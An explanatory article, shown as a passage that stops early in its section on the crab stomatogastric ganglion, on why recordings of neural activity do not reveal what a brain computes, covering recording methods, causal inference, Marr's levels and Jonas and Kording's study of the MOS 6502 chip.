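# Why recording a brain's activity does not reveal what it computes

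## What can be recorded from a brain, and what it would mean to read off a computation

Much of the evidence in neuroscience comes from recordings, which measure what brain cells do while an animal sees, chooses or moves. In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded the electrical pulses of a single nerve fibre. Researchers can now follow about a million cells in a mouse at once, and they have mapped the connections of an entire fruit fly brain. Explanations have come much more slowly. From such data researchers can often say which cells were active and predict how they will respond next time, but they can rarely say what the cells were computing, or how. Artificial neural networks pose a related problem, but they are easier to study because researchers can read and change every value inside them.

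### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives counts of about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, 70 million in a mouse, 140,000 in an adult fruit fly and 300 in the worm *C. elegans*. Each neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane, which signals from other cells raise or lower. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of roughly a millisecond that travels along its output fibre, the axon.

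The axon ends in synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength, which changes with experience. Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, which couple them electrically, without a neurotransmitter. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and their connections.

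### The instruments

Electrodes pick up spikes most directly. In a patch-clamp recording, a glass pipette seals onto the membrane of one neuron and measures its voltage, including changes too small to trigger a spike. The work is laborious and mostly done in tissue slices or cultured cells. Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with hundreds or thousands of recording sites, sit among the neurons instead. University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior* reports that they record hundreds to thousands of neurons at a time, in animals from fish to humans. Each site picks up several nearby cells and each cell appears at several sites, so software has to sort the spikes by cell afterwards (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). The probes also favour some neurons over others. *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels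 probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025) reports that a denser design more than doubled the number of neurons detected in mouse visual cortex, so the older probes had been missing at least half of the detectable neurons there.

Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. The glow lags behind the spikes: with GCaMP7f, a common version of the protein, it takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and 150 to fade by half, so a quick burst of spikes blurs into one rise. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*, a 2025 review, describes a microscope that records about a million neurons in a slab of tissue 5.4 by 6 millimetres and half a millimetre deep. *FACED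 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* reports recording 14,005 neurons in a smaller block that spans the full depth of a mouse's visual cortex, with a new image of the block every 366 milliseconds.

Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to the membrane voltage itself. The signal is faint. In living fish, the brightness changes by about 10%, while calcium signals often exceed 50%, and blood cells moving through the light can corrupt it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, overcame enough of these problems to scan about 85% of the brain's volume 200 times a second. They kept between 12,935 and 19,039 neurons per fish, at most a quarter of the roughly 78,000 in the brain. Other microscopes record faster but cover fewer neurons. Neuroscience News' *Engineers Redefined Light Delivery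 to Track Neural Firing* describes one called FlatMux, which follows nearly 200 neurons at up to 2,000 frames per second.

Electron microscopy shows a brain's structure but not its activity. Technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into layers tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software then traces every neuron from layer to layer, and people correct its mistakes. Methods that leave the skull closed measure activity but cannot resolve single neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that accompany them, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity.

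| Instrument | Coverage | Time resolution | Species | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-clamp electrode | Usually one neuron | Over 10,000 samples per second | Mostly slices and cultured cells, including human tissue | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Electrode arrays and probes | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons; up to about 100 at once from one probe in a human | 10,000 to 50,000 samples per second | Fish, reptiles, rodents, primates, humans | Zanichelli and colleagues; University of Washington |
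| Calcium imaging | About 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain; up to a million neurons in mouse cortex | Often 1 to 30 images per second; about 1 for the million neurons | Worm, fly, zebrafish larva, mouse | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Voltage imaging | 12,935 to 19,039 neurons in a zebrafish larva; nearly 200 in cortex with FlatMux | 200 images per second; up to 2,000 with FlatMux | Zebrafish larva, fly, mouse | Wang and colleagues; Neuroscience News |
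| Electron microscopy | Whole worm; whole fly brain; 1 mm³ of mouse cortex with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses; about 1 mm³ of human cortex | None (a still image of dead tissue) | Worm, fly, zebrafish larva, mouse, human | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| EEG and MEG | Mainly the outer brain; in EEG, each signal pools millions of neurons | EEG: 250 to over 1,000 samples per second | Mostly humans | Zanichelli and colleagues |
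| fMRI | Whole brain; each cubic millimetre pools tens of thousands of neurons | One image every 1 to 3 seconds, of a signal that takes about 10 seconds to rise and fall | Mostly humans | Zanichelli and colleagues |

Throughout the table, methods that cover more of the brain record more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and in 2025 no method had reached that while resolving single spikes in any animal. The zebrafish recordings of 2026 also fall well short of that standard. Musacchio recounts a 2011 survey of 56 studies by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, which found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate a doubling time closer to five years. At that pace, going from a million neurons to a whole mouse brain would take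 about three decades, if the physics of light and heat in living tissue allows it at all.

### What the recordings leave out

Even a complete recording of a brain's spikes would lack much of what causes them, including the strengths of the synapses. Electron microscopy shows where two neurons meet, but it does not directly show how strongly one affects the other, and it gives little information about which transmitters and receptors they use. It can also easily miss gap junctions, which are about 2 nanometres wide, because connectome projects typically work at 10 to 20 nanometres per pixel. Nor does a wiring diagram determine the physiological properties of the individual neurons in it (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*).

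Most large recordings miss voltage changes below the spiking threshold. Calcium imaging and probes outside the cell mainly detect a neuron's firing, although much of what a neuron does is add up excitation and inhibition without firing. A neuron that is silent because it receives no input looks the same in these recordings as one that is silent because strong inhibition cancels strong excitation. Patch-clamp electrodes and voltage imaging can distinguish the two, but only in the cells they reach.

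Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, and small signalling molecules called neuropeptides, also change how whole circuits respond. Neuropeptides can act for a long time because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them away. Zanichelli and colleagues count validated fluorescent sensors for about 12 to 15 of these substances, out of hundreds. A circuit may therefore switch from one way of working to another for reasons the recording doesn't capture.

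The largest omission from a recording is usually other neurons. A recording of a million cells covers about 1% of a mouse brain, and the remaining 99% send signals into the recorded part. Researchers cannot easily fill this gap from a connectome, because very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same individual.

### Recording, decoding, predicting and explaining

Reports of progress in neuroscience often treat several achievements of differing difficulty as one. Recording activity means detecting which neurons fired and when. Researchers usually then look for tuning, which is how a neuron's activity varies with some feature of a stimulus or movement. In an early example, Adrian found that a stronger stimulus sent more pulses per second along the nerve.

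A decoder is a model that predicts the stimulus, the task or the thought from neural activity. Decoders can be very useful even without a theory of how the brain works. Neuralink did not need to know how the brain plans a movement to build a decoder that lets people with paralysis, each implanted with 1,024 electrodes, move a computer cursor at up to 8 bits per second. A successful decoder shows that the activity carries information about what the decoder predicts, but not whether the rest of the brain uses that information.

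An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting neural activity from the stimulus or task. Forecasts predict future activity from past activity. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found that, in a simulated zebrafish, the error of such forecasts could not in practice be used to identify the true mechanism. A model can also predict one neuron's activity from the other neurons recorded with it. Stevenson and Kording compared models of this kind with models based on tuning alone. The tuning models did not improve with larger recordings, because each neuron was modelled separately. The models that included the other neurons improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of those neurons, at least while the recordings covered only a small part of the circuit. This improvement is weak evidence about wiring, because a neighbour that receives the same input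 is a good predictor of a neuron even if no synapse joins the two.

Explaining a system also requires identifying its mechanism, meaning its parts, what each does and how they interact to produce its behaviour. A proposed mechanism implies claims about situations outside the recording, such as what will happen if a certain group of cells falls silent. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer convincingly but would still make up an answer about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

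### Marr's three levels

Even a list of a system's parts and their interactions may not explain what the system is for. To address this, the British neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed in *Vision* that any machine that processes information should be explained at three levels. The computational theory states what problem the machine solves, and why. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The hardware level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

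Marr's own example was a cash register, which *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes level by level. The problem is addition, which follows rules such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the items makes no difference. The algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine. Wires and transistors carry out the algorithm. An engineer who measured every voltage in the register would have complete data on the wires and transistors, but would have to guess that the register was adding before knowing what to look for in the data.

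The levels constrain each other only loosely. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used an earlier version with four levels and called them "nearly independent". Many algorithms solve the same problem, and many devices can run the same algorithm, so more physical detail does not automatically produce an explanation. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looks back at a 2014 book in which the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini argued that simulating a vast circuit in subcellular detail was unlikely to help explain what the circuit computes.

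One simulated case shows how easily the middle level slips away. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, built two networks that solve the same problem, which is to keep a running total of an input. Both obey the equation

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where z lists the activity of the D neurons, u is the input, b sets how strongly each neuron receives it, J contains the connection strengths, and τ is the time in which the activity of a lone neuron fades. In a "line attractor" network, one pattern of activity feeds back on itself with a strength of exactly one (J has an eigenvalue of 1). The feedback cancels the fading, so the pattern stays wherever the input left it. In a feedforward chain no pattern sustains itself, and all the eigenvalues of J are zero. Each pattern instead excites the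 next one along, and the memory lasts until the activity runs off the end, after a time of the order of D × τ.

The researchers then recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both fits were excellent. They classified each fit with an existing score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's slowest time constant to its second slowest, where anything above 1 suggests a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which was correct for the line attractor but wrong for the chain. Five variables are too few to form a long chain, so the fitted model could only produce a long memory through a self-sustaining pattern. An experimenter who gets such a score from real data cannot tell from the quality of the fit whether the recorded network is a line attractor or a chain.

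This difficulty can arise even with a single cell. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a neuron that followed Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's classic equations, and concluded that a model that recovers the hidden states does not necessarily have the neuron's mechanism.

### Three neurons and four circuits

The same ambiguity appears in a circuit small enough to check by hand. Suppose an experimenter records three neurons, A, B and C. A and B always fire together, and C always fires one step later. At least four circuits would produce this recording. A alone may drive C, or B alone may drive it. Both may connect to C, with either one enough to make it fire. Or none of the three may affect the others, and an unrecorded neuron D drives them all, with a slightly longer path to C.

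A statistical model does not help. If the model predicts C as w₁ × A + w₂ × B, where 1 is a spike and 0 is silence, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly because A and B always have the same value. The weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2. A longer recording does not narrow the choice if A and B still always match. The mechanism is therefore not identifiable from the data, meaning that more than one mechanism would fit them.

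A perturbation, which is a deliberate change to part of the system, breaks the coincidence. Here is what C would do in each circuit:

| True circuit | Stimulate A alone | Stimulate B alone | Silence A | Silence B | Silence both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives C | Fires | Stays silent | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| B drives C | Stays silent | Fires | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Either drives C | Fires | Fires | Continues | Continues | Stops |
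| D drives all three | Stays silent | Stays silent | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Stimulating A and B in turn distinguishes the four circuits, but silencing them in turn does not, because C stays active both when either A or B is enough to drive it and when neither affects it. Distinguishing those two cases requires silencing A and B together. The choice of perturbation also depends on which circuits the experimenter has thought of. If C needed input from A and B at the same moment, stimulating either alone would do nothing, just as in the circuit with D, but silencing either alone would stop C, which it would not do in the circuit with D.

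Real neurons are noisier than this, and A will sometimes fire without B. Even many observations of those moments generally do not establish whether one neuron drives the other, for a reason Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*. Write the activity of the receiving neuron as Y = βX + U, where X is the activity of the supposed cause, β its true effect and U everything else that acts on Y. A regression of Y on X returns β only if X and U are uncorrelated. In a brain they seldom are, since the same waves of network activity reach both neurons. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, call this the "common input" problem and propose to reduce it by recording many small groups of neurons in turn, so that a cell missed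 in one session is recorded in another.

In principle, passive recording can sometimes be enough. Qian and colleagues also analyzed a linear network in which independent noise perturbs every neuron, and found that a long enough recording of all the neurons recovers the connections, because the noise in effect replaces deliberate perturbations. But this method requires recording every neuron and making the right assumptions about the noise, and experiments on mammals meet neither condition.

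Perturbing neurons has its own difficulties. The cleanest test stimulates exactly one neuron, but this takes an electrode in or against the cell or a finely focused laser, so each experiment covers few cells. Optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons to make them sensitive to light, reaches many more. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* describes a 2026 probe that can act on thousands of neurons with light and record the results at 960 sites. But if one flash excites several neurons at once, it is again hard to tell which of them caused a later response. Lepperød and colleagues simulated a case in which light excited both A and B, but only B had a connection to C. The standard correlation method wrongly identified A as driving C too.

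Their remedy uses the brief period after each spike when a neuron cannot fire again. Because of this period, some flashes fail to excite A but still reach B. Which flashes fail is close to random, and the method relies on this. It compares C's activity after the flashes that failed to excite A with its activity after the others, then divides the difference by the corresponding difference in A's firing. After a further correction for what the network was already doing, the method could tell connected pairs from unconnected ones in the simulations.

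A connectome, or wiring diagram, can reduce the number of tests. The fruit fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, too many to test one by one, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse, which would leave some two million to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a 2024 paper by Pospisil and colleagues, proposes using the connectome as a first guess about where direct effects lie, then measuring their size with light. So far, the support for this plan also comes from a simulated brain. Lepperød and colleagues say they relied on simulation because they knew of no clean dataset with both recordings and the ground truth, the known correct answer needed to check a method.

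## A computer chip studied with the methods of neuroscience

Researchers can record a computer chip completely and check their conclusions against how it is known to work, which Lepperød and colleagues could not do for brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a 1970s processor while it started up three video games, recorded every transistor, and analyzed the recordings with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Many of the results looked like results from real brains, but together they did not explain how the processor works.

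### The radio and the computer

Others had already described such a study as a thought experiment. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in an essay whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, from which anyone with the parts could build another radio. As Brown (2014) retells it in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Lazebnik's biologist would instead collect a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each, and report that the damaged radios make a statistically significant buzz. More experiments of this kind would add boxes and arrows to a diagram, but nobody could build a radio from it.

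Brown adapted the story to neuroscientists studying a desktop computer. One researcher puts an EEG cap on the motherboard and finds high-frequency activity at the disk controller whenever the computer reads a file. Others film the heat that the parts give off and call the processor a hub, because its activity correlates with that of many other parts. A neurophysiologist lowers an electrode into the arithmetic circuits, finds a spot that responds weakly to certain numbers, and calls it a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty video have damaged video cards. Some of this work is useful, since the researchers can diagnose a broken disk controller from the heat images alone. But none of them learns how a computer computes, and Brown blamed neuroscience's lack of a shared theory of mechanisms.

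### How the chip works

Jonas and Kording ran the analyses, whereas Lazebnik and Brown had invented their results. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console used it or a nearly identical version. The programmer Greg James and two brothers named Silverman had already recovered its wiring. They dissolved the casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the 4 by 3.5 millimetre chip through a light microscope, and traced its parts with software and by hand, much as connectome teams do. They identified 3,510 transistors in the images and inferred from the rest of the circuit another 1,018, which hold wires at a high voltage by default.

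The reconstruction is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as the chip's "behaviours". They recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so the recordings show the games starting up without a player.

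Engineers explain such a chip as a hierarchy with a cycle at the top. In each cycle, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts on or off. These parts include registers, which each hold one byte (eight binary digits), and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder connects them to this unit, a register stores the result, and a later instruction may write it back to memory.

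The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which in turn contains one-bit adders. A one-bit adder handles a single column of a sum. It takes one digit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the previous column. The sum digit is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1. The carry to the next column is 1 if at least two of them are, which engineers write as

carry = ab + bc + ca

where ab means "a and b" and the plus sign means "or". A few logic gates compute each of these functions, and a few transistors make up each gate. Jonas and Kording did not expect the methods of neuroscience to deliver the whole hierarchy. They asked whether each method would bring a researcher closer to it.

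### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording studied the chip's wiring first. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had designed an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections and positions, and also tried it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. Each transistor has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them controls whether current flows between the other two. The algorithm found a group of transistors that store a digit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and two groups that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. Another group controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

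These groups match the chip's original schematics, so the algorithm did find real structure. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the groups reflect how the designers used it. They don't show what a register is for or in what order instructions use the registers. Jonas and Kording do not conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, since they could not have simulated the chip without this one.

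They next damaged the chip one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of lesions. In each run they forced one transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game by this test, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

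A researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistakenly call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that one transistor in the adder, when forced on, fixes the carry out of the fourth column at 1. Whenever that carry should be 0, the sum is 16 too large. If Space Invaders and Pitfall use the affected sums only to position objects on the screen, they still draw a first frame, with some objects in the wrong place. If Donkey Kong uses one of those sums to find its next instruction, it crashes. The transistor is then necessary only for Donkey Kong, although it carries digits in any program's sums.

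The lesion experiment shows that a game fails without a particular transistor, but not that the transistor's function is specific to that game. A fourth game, which wasn't tested, might need the same transistor. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal seemed harmless may matter only later in a game, or their loss may corrupt the picture without preventing it from appearing. Experiments that silence parts of an animal's brain are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a behavior can depend on a part whose function isn't specific to that behavior.

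### Tuning, correlations and rhythms

Jonas and Kording counted every switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, to imitate recordings of neurons. They then compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a tuning curve with a single peak, as a neuron in sensory cortex might. Yet none of the five examples they show directly helps set the brightness. The tuning probably arose because the games pass through stages that differ both in what is on the screen and in what the chip is doing.

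Correlations between transistors were equally uninformative. The researchers measured which of 64 transistors fired together from moment to moment. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them fired at once. Real neurons show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination overall, which neuroscientists often study in the hope of learning how the neurons interact. The chip's interactions are simple and fully known, but these statistics don't show what they are.

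Electrodes in a brain can also pick up the local field potential, a slow signal that pools the activity of many nearby cells. Jonas and Kording made an equivalent by averaging the switching of transistors within regions of the chip, giving less weight to those farther away (with a standard deviation of 500 micrometres, an eighth of the chip's length). The resulting signals looked much like brain signals. Their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, and some regions had rhythms of their own. Neuroscientists often take such a power law as evidence that a brain is at a critical point between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies. The chip's rhythms are by-products of repetitive computation and do not help move information between regions. Finding similar rhythms in a brain is therefore weak evidence that they help move information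 there.

### Granger causality

The same averaged signals served for a test of Granger causality, a common way to look for influence between brain regions. The test asks whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another signal, Y, better than Y's own past does. In its simplest form it compares two models:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + e(t)

Y(t) = a′₁Y(t−1) + … + a′ₖY(t−k) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₖX(t−k) + e′(t)

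Here k is the number of past time steps, the a and b terms are fitted weights, and e and e′ are the prediction errors without and with X. A usual measure of the improvement is ln(var(e)/var(e′)). If adding X halves the error variance, the measure is ln 2, or about 0.69, and X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The conditional version, which Jonas and Kording used with 20 past steps, includes the past of the other recorded regions in both models to rule out influences that pass through them.

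Despite its name, this is a test of prediction. If an unrecorded source affects X before it affects Y, the result can be positive even when X has no effect on Y, as could happen with neuron D in the three-neuron example. Including the other regions solves the problem only if the source is among them.

Jonas and Kording applied the test to five regions: two parts of the decoder, the registers, the accumulator (the register that receives the results of arithmetic) and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. The results correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But they also showed communication between the two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although these work independently, and no influence of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall, although there is one. Without the schematics,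 a researcher could not have told the correct results from the wrong ones. Even if every result had been correct, they would have shown only that the registers affect the accumulator, not that the chip was adding.

### Recording every transistor at once

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. Large recordings are hard to read, so neuroscientists often look for a few patterns that account for most of the activity, which is called dimensionality reduction. Jonas and Kording used a method called non-negative matrix factorization. If X is a table of every transistor's activity over time, the method finds two smaller tables without negative numbers, W and H, that minimize the squared error ‖X − WH‖². One table describes which transistors take part in each pattern, and the other describes how strong the pattern is at each moment. They chose six patterns because that number gave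 the most interpretable results.

This analysis came closest to a discovery. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. All three signals are real and important. But the researchers recognised them by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 known signals, and no such list exists for a brain. Knowing that a chip has a clock also reveals little about what it computes, since the same clock runs during every program. Neuroscientists often find that such a pattern follows some variable of interest and infer that the brain uses the variable. The chip gives some support to that inference, because it does use its clock, but the inference does not explain how the brain uses the variable.

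### Would better experiments have worked?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study from the start. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some audience members at an MIT workshop told Jonas they had had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused the researchers of attacking a straw man. They made that accusation partly because the experiments were crude. Starting a video game uses many parts of the chip at once, but a good experimenter would try to isolate one function.

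Jonas and Kording accept the point. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step, and that control over the exact code running at the moment of each lesion would have helped further. But they argue that neuroscientists rarely have such control either, because even a simple laboratory task engages attention and several senses as well as the process under study.

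Controlling what a processor runs can reveal much about how it works. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes AI agents that write test programs, run them on a processor and infer hidden properties of its design from the measurements. The agents studied two commercial processors without access to implementation details. Unlike an experimenter studying a mouse's brain, they can run whatever program best separates two hypotheses, and they know in advance what kinds of parts a processor is likely to have.

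In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests an experiment that Jonas and Kording left out. A researcher could set the voltages on a single transistor and observe the output, then repeat this with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then with small circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring, the results might give a description that would satisfy an engineer. This would very likely work on the chip, because an adder's output depends on its inputs in a fixed way. Benster asks what the brain's equivalent of an adder would be, and whether the brain has such modules at all.

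Even on the chip, the experimenter would need to control more than one transistor at a time, because what a part does when stimulated depends on the state of the rest of the circuit. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same simulation, briefly changed one transistor and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. Changing one transistor had no effect on any other, even though it was wired to its neighbours. Changing transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at one moment and barely anything at another, so a map of effects made at one moment can be wrong at the next.

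### Would the methods work better on a brain?

A more basic objection is that nobody should expect methods made for brains to work on chips. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A chip does the same thing every time, but a brain's responses vary. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. Learning physically changes a brain's connections, while a chip's programs are separate from its hardware. Brains evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications.

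Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is also free of noise, and researchers can run any experiment on it. They see little reason to think the same methods would be more meaningful on a brain.

Neither side is right about every method. Spare circuits make lesions harder to interpret, because removing an important part may have no visible effect. Learning weakens the analogy with the Donkey Kong transistor. The game's program is stored outside the processor, so no part of the processor could have been built for it, but an animal that practises a task may develop neurons specialised for it. Noise can help reveal connections, as in the linear network of Qian and colleagues, but a deterministic chip has no noise. Wang and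 Kording found many transistors with identical activity over short periods and had to discard the duplicates because they could not tell them apart using passive recordings.

The chip shows that tuning, rhythms and power laws can appear in a system where the usual interpretations of them are wrong. This does not prove that the methods fail on brains, but anyone who relies on those interpretations for a brain needs evidence that the brain differs from the chip in the relevant way.

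### Better methods for finding a circuit's parts

Jonas and Kording used tools they call "classic", and engineers had already developed stronger ones for circuits. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes software that starts with an unlabelled list of gates and their connections. The software examines small groups of gates with at most six inputs, works out what logical function each group computes, and compares it with a library of known functions. If a group computes ab + bc + ca, it may be the carry of a one-bit adder. If several such groups form a chain, with each one's output feeding the next, they are probably part of an adder for longer numbers. In a unit for decimal-point arithmetic, the software found 37 adders and subtractors this way.

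Across eight test circuits, the software identified the function of between 45% and 93% of the gates. In a much larger chip with over 375,000 elements, it covered 68% of the gates that remained after simplification. So software can recover much of a circuit's organisation from its wiring alone. Using it on the 6502 would first require grouping the transistors into gates, but nothing suggests that this would be a serious obstacle.

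Neuroscientists have some candidates for the brain's standard parts, but no agreed library of them. The software finds adders because its designers knew what an adder is and that the circuit probably contained some. Jonas and Kording had made the same point about their own study, noting that they could have searched for adders had they known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies the lesson of the 6502 to AI systems, likewise concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data would not have made up for it.

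Even with a catalogue, the work is far from automatic. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering designs from hardware. Researchers now have many algorithms for dividing a circuit into modules and identifying them, but these often rely on incompatible assumptions or hand-adjusted settings, and no system does the whole job. Prior work has proposed only manual analysis by experts for the last step, interpreting the recovered algorithm in the context of its use. The results are also hard to check. The reviewers examined published software and data from 30 papers and could reproduce the key results of only seven.

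Wang and Kording trained a neural network to infer from activity alone which transistors affect which others. They trained it on pairs of transistors from one half of the chip, where perturbing single transistors had established the true effects, and tested it on pairs from the other half. True effects are rare (about 300 of 36,000 pairs in one early period), so a method can look accurate while missing nearly all of them. The researchers therefore measured average precision, which is higher when a method ranks true causes above other pairs and is 1 for a perfect ranking. When the chip ran Donkey Kong, Granger causality and simple correlation both averaged 0.13, and the trained network averaged 0.48. Without further training, the network scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

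This is a large improvement, and it shows that the recordings contained causal information that the standard methods had missed. But the network still ranked many unrelated pairs too highly, and it could learn only because the researchers had already perturbed thousands of transistors to obtain the correct answers. Its output is also a list of pairs, from which someone would still have to work out that the chip has registers and an adder.

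### Testing methods where the answer is known

The study's most practical proposal is to test methods on systems people already understand before trusting those methods on brains. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers need suitable data to tell whether their algorithms work, but need working algorithms to tell whether the data are worth collecting. A simulated chip avoids this problem because it supplies as much data as researchers want, allows every perturbation and has a known structure they can check their results against.

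A method tested on a chip can succeed by exploiting something peculiar to chips, as a search for adders would, and then be useless on a brain. A method can also fail on the chip because it depends on something only brains have. The fairest test system therefore shares with the brain the properties that the method relies on. Researchers have since built closer substitutes, including a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they then try to recover.

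A test also needs a standard of success. Lazebnik's standard was the ability to repair a broken system, while Jonas and Kording looked for an account of the chip's hierarchy. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to both by formally defining reverse engineering in terms of the smallest interventions. Such a definition would at least let two researchers agree on whether a method had succeeded.

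Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that artificial neural networks were also hard to understand, even though people had built them. Researchers who study those networks now want standard test systems too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares such systems to the fruit fly and other species that biologists study intensively, so that each laboratory can check its results against earlier work. It proposes using networks that are cheap to use, have public training data and exist in several versions trained from different random starting points. The field had not agreed on which networks to choose, and the paper warns that a poor choice could encourage methods that work only on the test systems.

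## The crab's stomach circuit: the same rhythm from different parts

Copies of the MOS 6502 share one circuit diagram, so what an engineer learns from one applies to the others. Neural circuits vary much more between animals of the same species. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Researchers know its neurons, connections and function, and have worked out how it produces its main rhythm. They have also found that circuits with very different synapses and membranes can produce that rhythm, so they cannot tell from a recording of the rhythm which of these circuits an animal has.

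### How the rhythm arises

The ganglion has 25 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, according to the review *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*. They generate the gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing, and the pyloric rhythm, which drives the pumping and filtering of chewed food. Both rhythms continue when researchers remove this part of the nervous system and keep it in a dish of saline. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the pyloric rhythm runs constantly and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle, and neurons in other ganglia can start it (*Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, 2021).

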